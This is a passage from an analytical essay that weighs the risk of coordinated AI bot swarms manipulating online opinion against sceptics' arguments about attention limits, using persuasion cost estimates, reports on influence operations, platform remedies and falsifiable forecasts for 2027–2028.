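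Their main worry is "synthetic consensus". People judge what is normal partly by what others seem to think, so thousands of different-sounding accounts could make a fringe opinion look popular. A swarm could also test many versions of a message and spread whichever works best, or harass a politician or journalist so heavily that they withdraw from public life. The article presents these harms as possibilities that depend on how platforms and governments behave. Jonas Kunst, a co-author of the article, says in University of British Columbia's *Swarms of coordinated AI bots can flood online communities and threaten democracy* (2026) that the group is "not predicting outcomes" but argues that coordinated AI lowers the cost of influence.

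*Don't Panic Yet*, an essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that production costs never held manipulation back. The internet already contains plenty of false and low-quality material that hardly anyone reads. To have an effect, a message must first get people's attention, which is the "main bottleneck", and then persuade them, which is hard even for professionals. In one experiment the essay cites, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months, with minimal effect. The essay adds that people who consume misinformation mostly go looking for it, so making more of it does little unless there is unmet demand.

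In 2016 the Internet Research Agency's posts on Twitter reached a small audience. Schroeder and colleagues report that 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They treat this as evidence of the limits of operations run by people, which AI could remove. A sceptic would say that the agency already had plenty of posts but too few readers, so more posts would not have helped.

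#### The price of attention

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that persuading voters with a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per vote, compared with $100 when people do the persuading. The main difficulty was getting people to talk to the chatbot. Of 8,253 Meta users who saw an advert for it, only 73 had a conversation in which they made at least two statements. At that rate, showing the advert to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes, or roughly one vote for every 19 conversations.

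If each conversation takes ten replies from the cheap open-weight model, 19 conversations cost about 41 cents, less than 1% of the estimated price of a vote. A campaign that advertises would therefore save almost nothing if the model were free. This strongly supports the sceptics' point about attention.

But fake accounts can get attention without paying for adverts, by replying under popular posts, joining groups and messaging strangers. If they can find willing listeners for less than adverts do, the cost of a vote could fall a long way, and the sceptics' bottleneck would be much weaker. If platforms keep the accounts' reach low, the bottleneck would stay as it is.

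So far the evidence leans towards the sceptics. Neither IntelEye's agents nor the Iranian meme accounts had much known effect, and other operators still try to borrow credibility from elsewhere. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described Russian and Iranian campaigns that used invented journalists and a think tank to spread their messages. Operators would have less need for fake journalists if they could gain an audience cheaply with a swarm.

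The sceptical case also has gaps. The advertising experiments tested messages that people could recognise as adverts, which is a poor test of whether a crowd of apparently independent strangers changes what seems normal. No field study of an agent network has measured that effect. The essay is also about elections, so its arguments do not carry over to fraud. A scammer needs only one success among several thousand targets, not a change in the whole public's politics, and the cost of conversation did constrain scammers.

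The two sides disagree less about remedies. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to stop paying for content that swarms spread, discount fake engagement in their rankings and publish audited figures on bot traffic. All three measures reduce v, and they make sense whether or not the sceptics are right about persuasion. Schroeder and colleagues also support stronger proof of identity, but they warn that millions of people have no identification and that dissidents need anonymity.

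Public suspicion could do harm even if swarms persuade nobody. Kevin Leyton-Brown, another co-author, told the University of British Columbia that people may come to distrust unknown voices on social media, which would help celebrities and make it harder for grassroots messages to spread. Limiting the reach of new accounts could have the same effect, so platforms should keep the limits short and let established users vouch for newcomers.

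### Forecasts

If the cost calculations are right, codes for most platforms should stay cheap, local numbers for messaging apps should become relatively more expensive, and agents should spread first in work that people now do by hand. The forecasts below make these expectations specific enough to be proved wrong with public data. The percentages are judgements, and the price forecasts assume that the Cambridge index will still be published and that its mix of vendors will stay roughly comparable.

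| Forecast | Probability | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The worldwide average price of a code for X stays below 20 cents throughout 2027 | 80% | A monthly average of 20 cents or more |
| In the second half of 2027, a WhatsApp code costs at least 12 times as much as one for X, up from about ten times in the year to July 2025 | 60% | A ratio below 12 |
| In October 2027, a year after Britain's SIM farm ban took effect, codes for British numbers still cost less on average than codes for American ones | 80% | A British average equal to or above the American one |
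| The next NATO centre test to report prices finds that comments cost less than one euro cent each | 65% | An average of one cent or more |
| By the end of 2027, Meta reports removing a network of at least 1,000 accounts that agents both opened and ran | 60% | No such network in its threat reports by then |
| By the end of 2027, a court case, police report or academic study documents a scam operation in which agents write most of the messages to victims | 70% | No such case in public by then |
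| At the end of 2027, none of Facebook, Instagram, X and TikTok requires an attested phone or a personhood credential from every new user worldwide | 90% | One of them introduces such a rule |
| By the end of 2028, no published field study finds that a network of fake accounts shifted a national vote by one percentage point or more | 90% | A study that finds such a shift |
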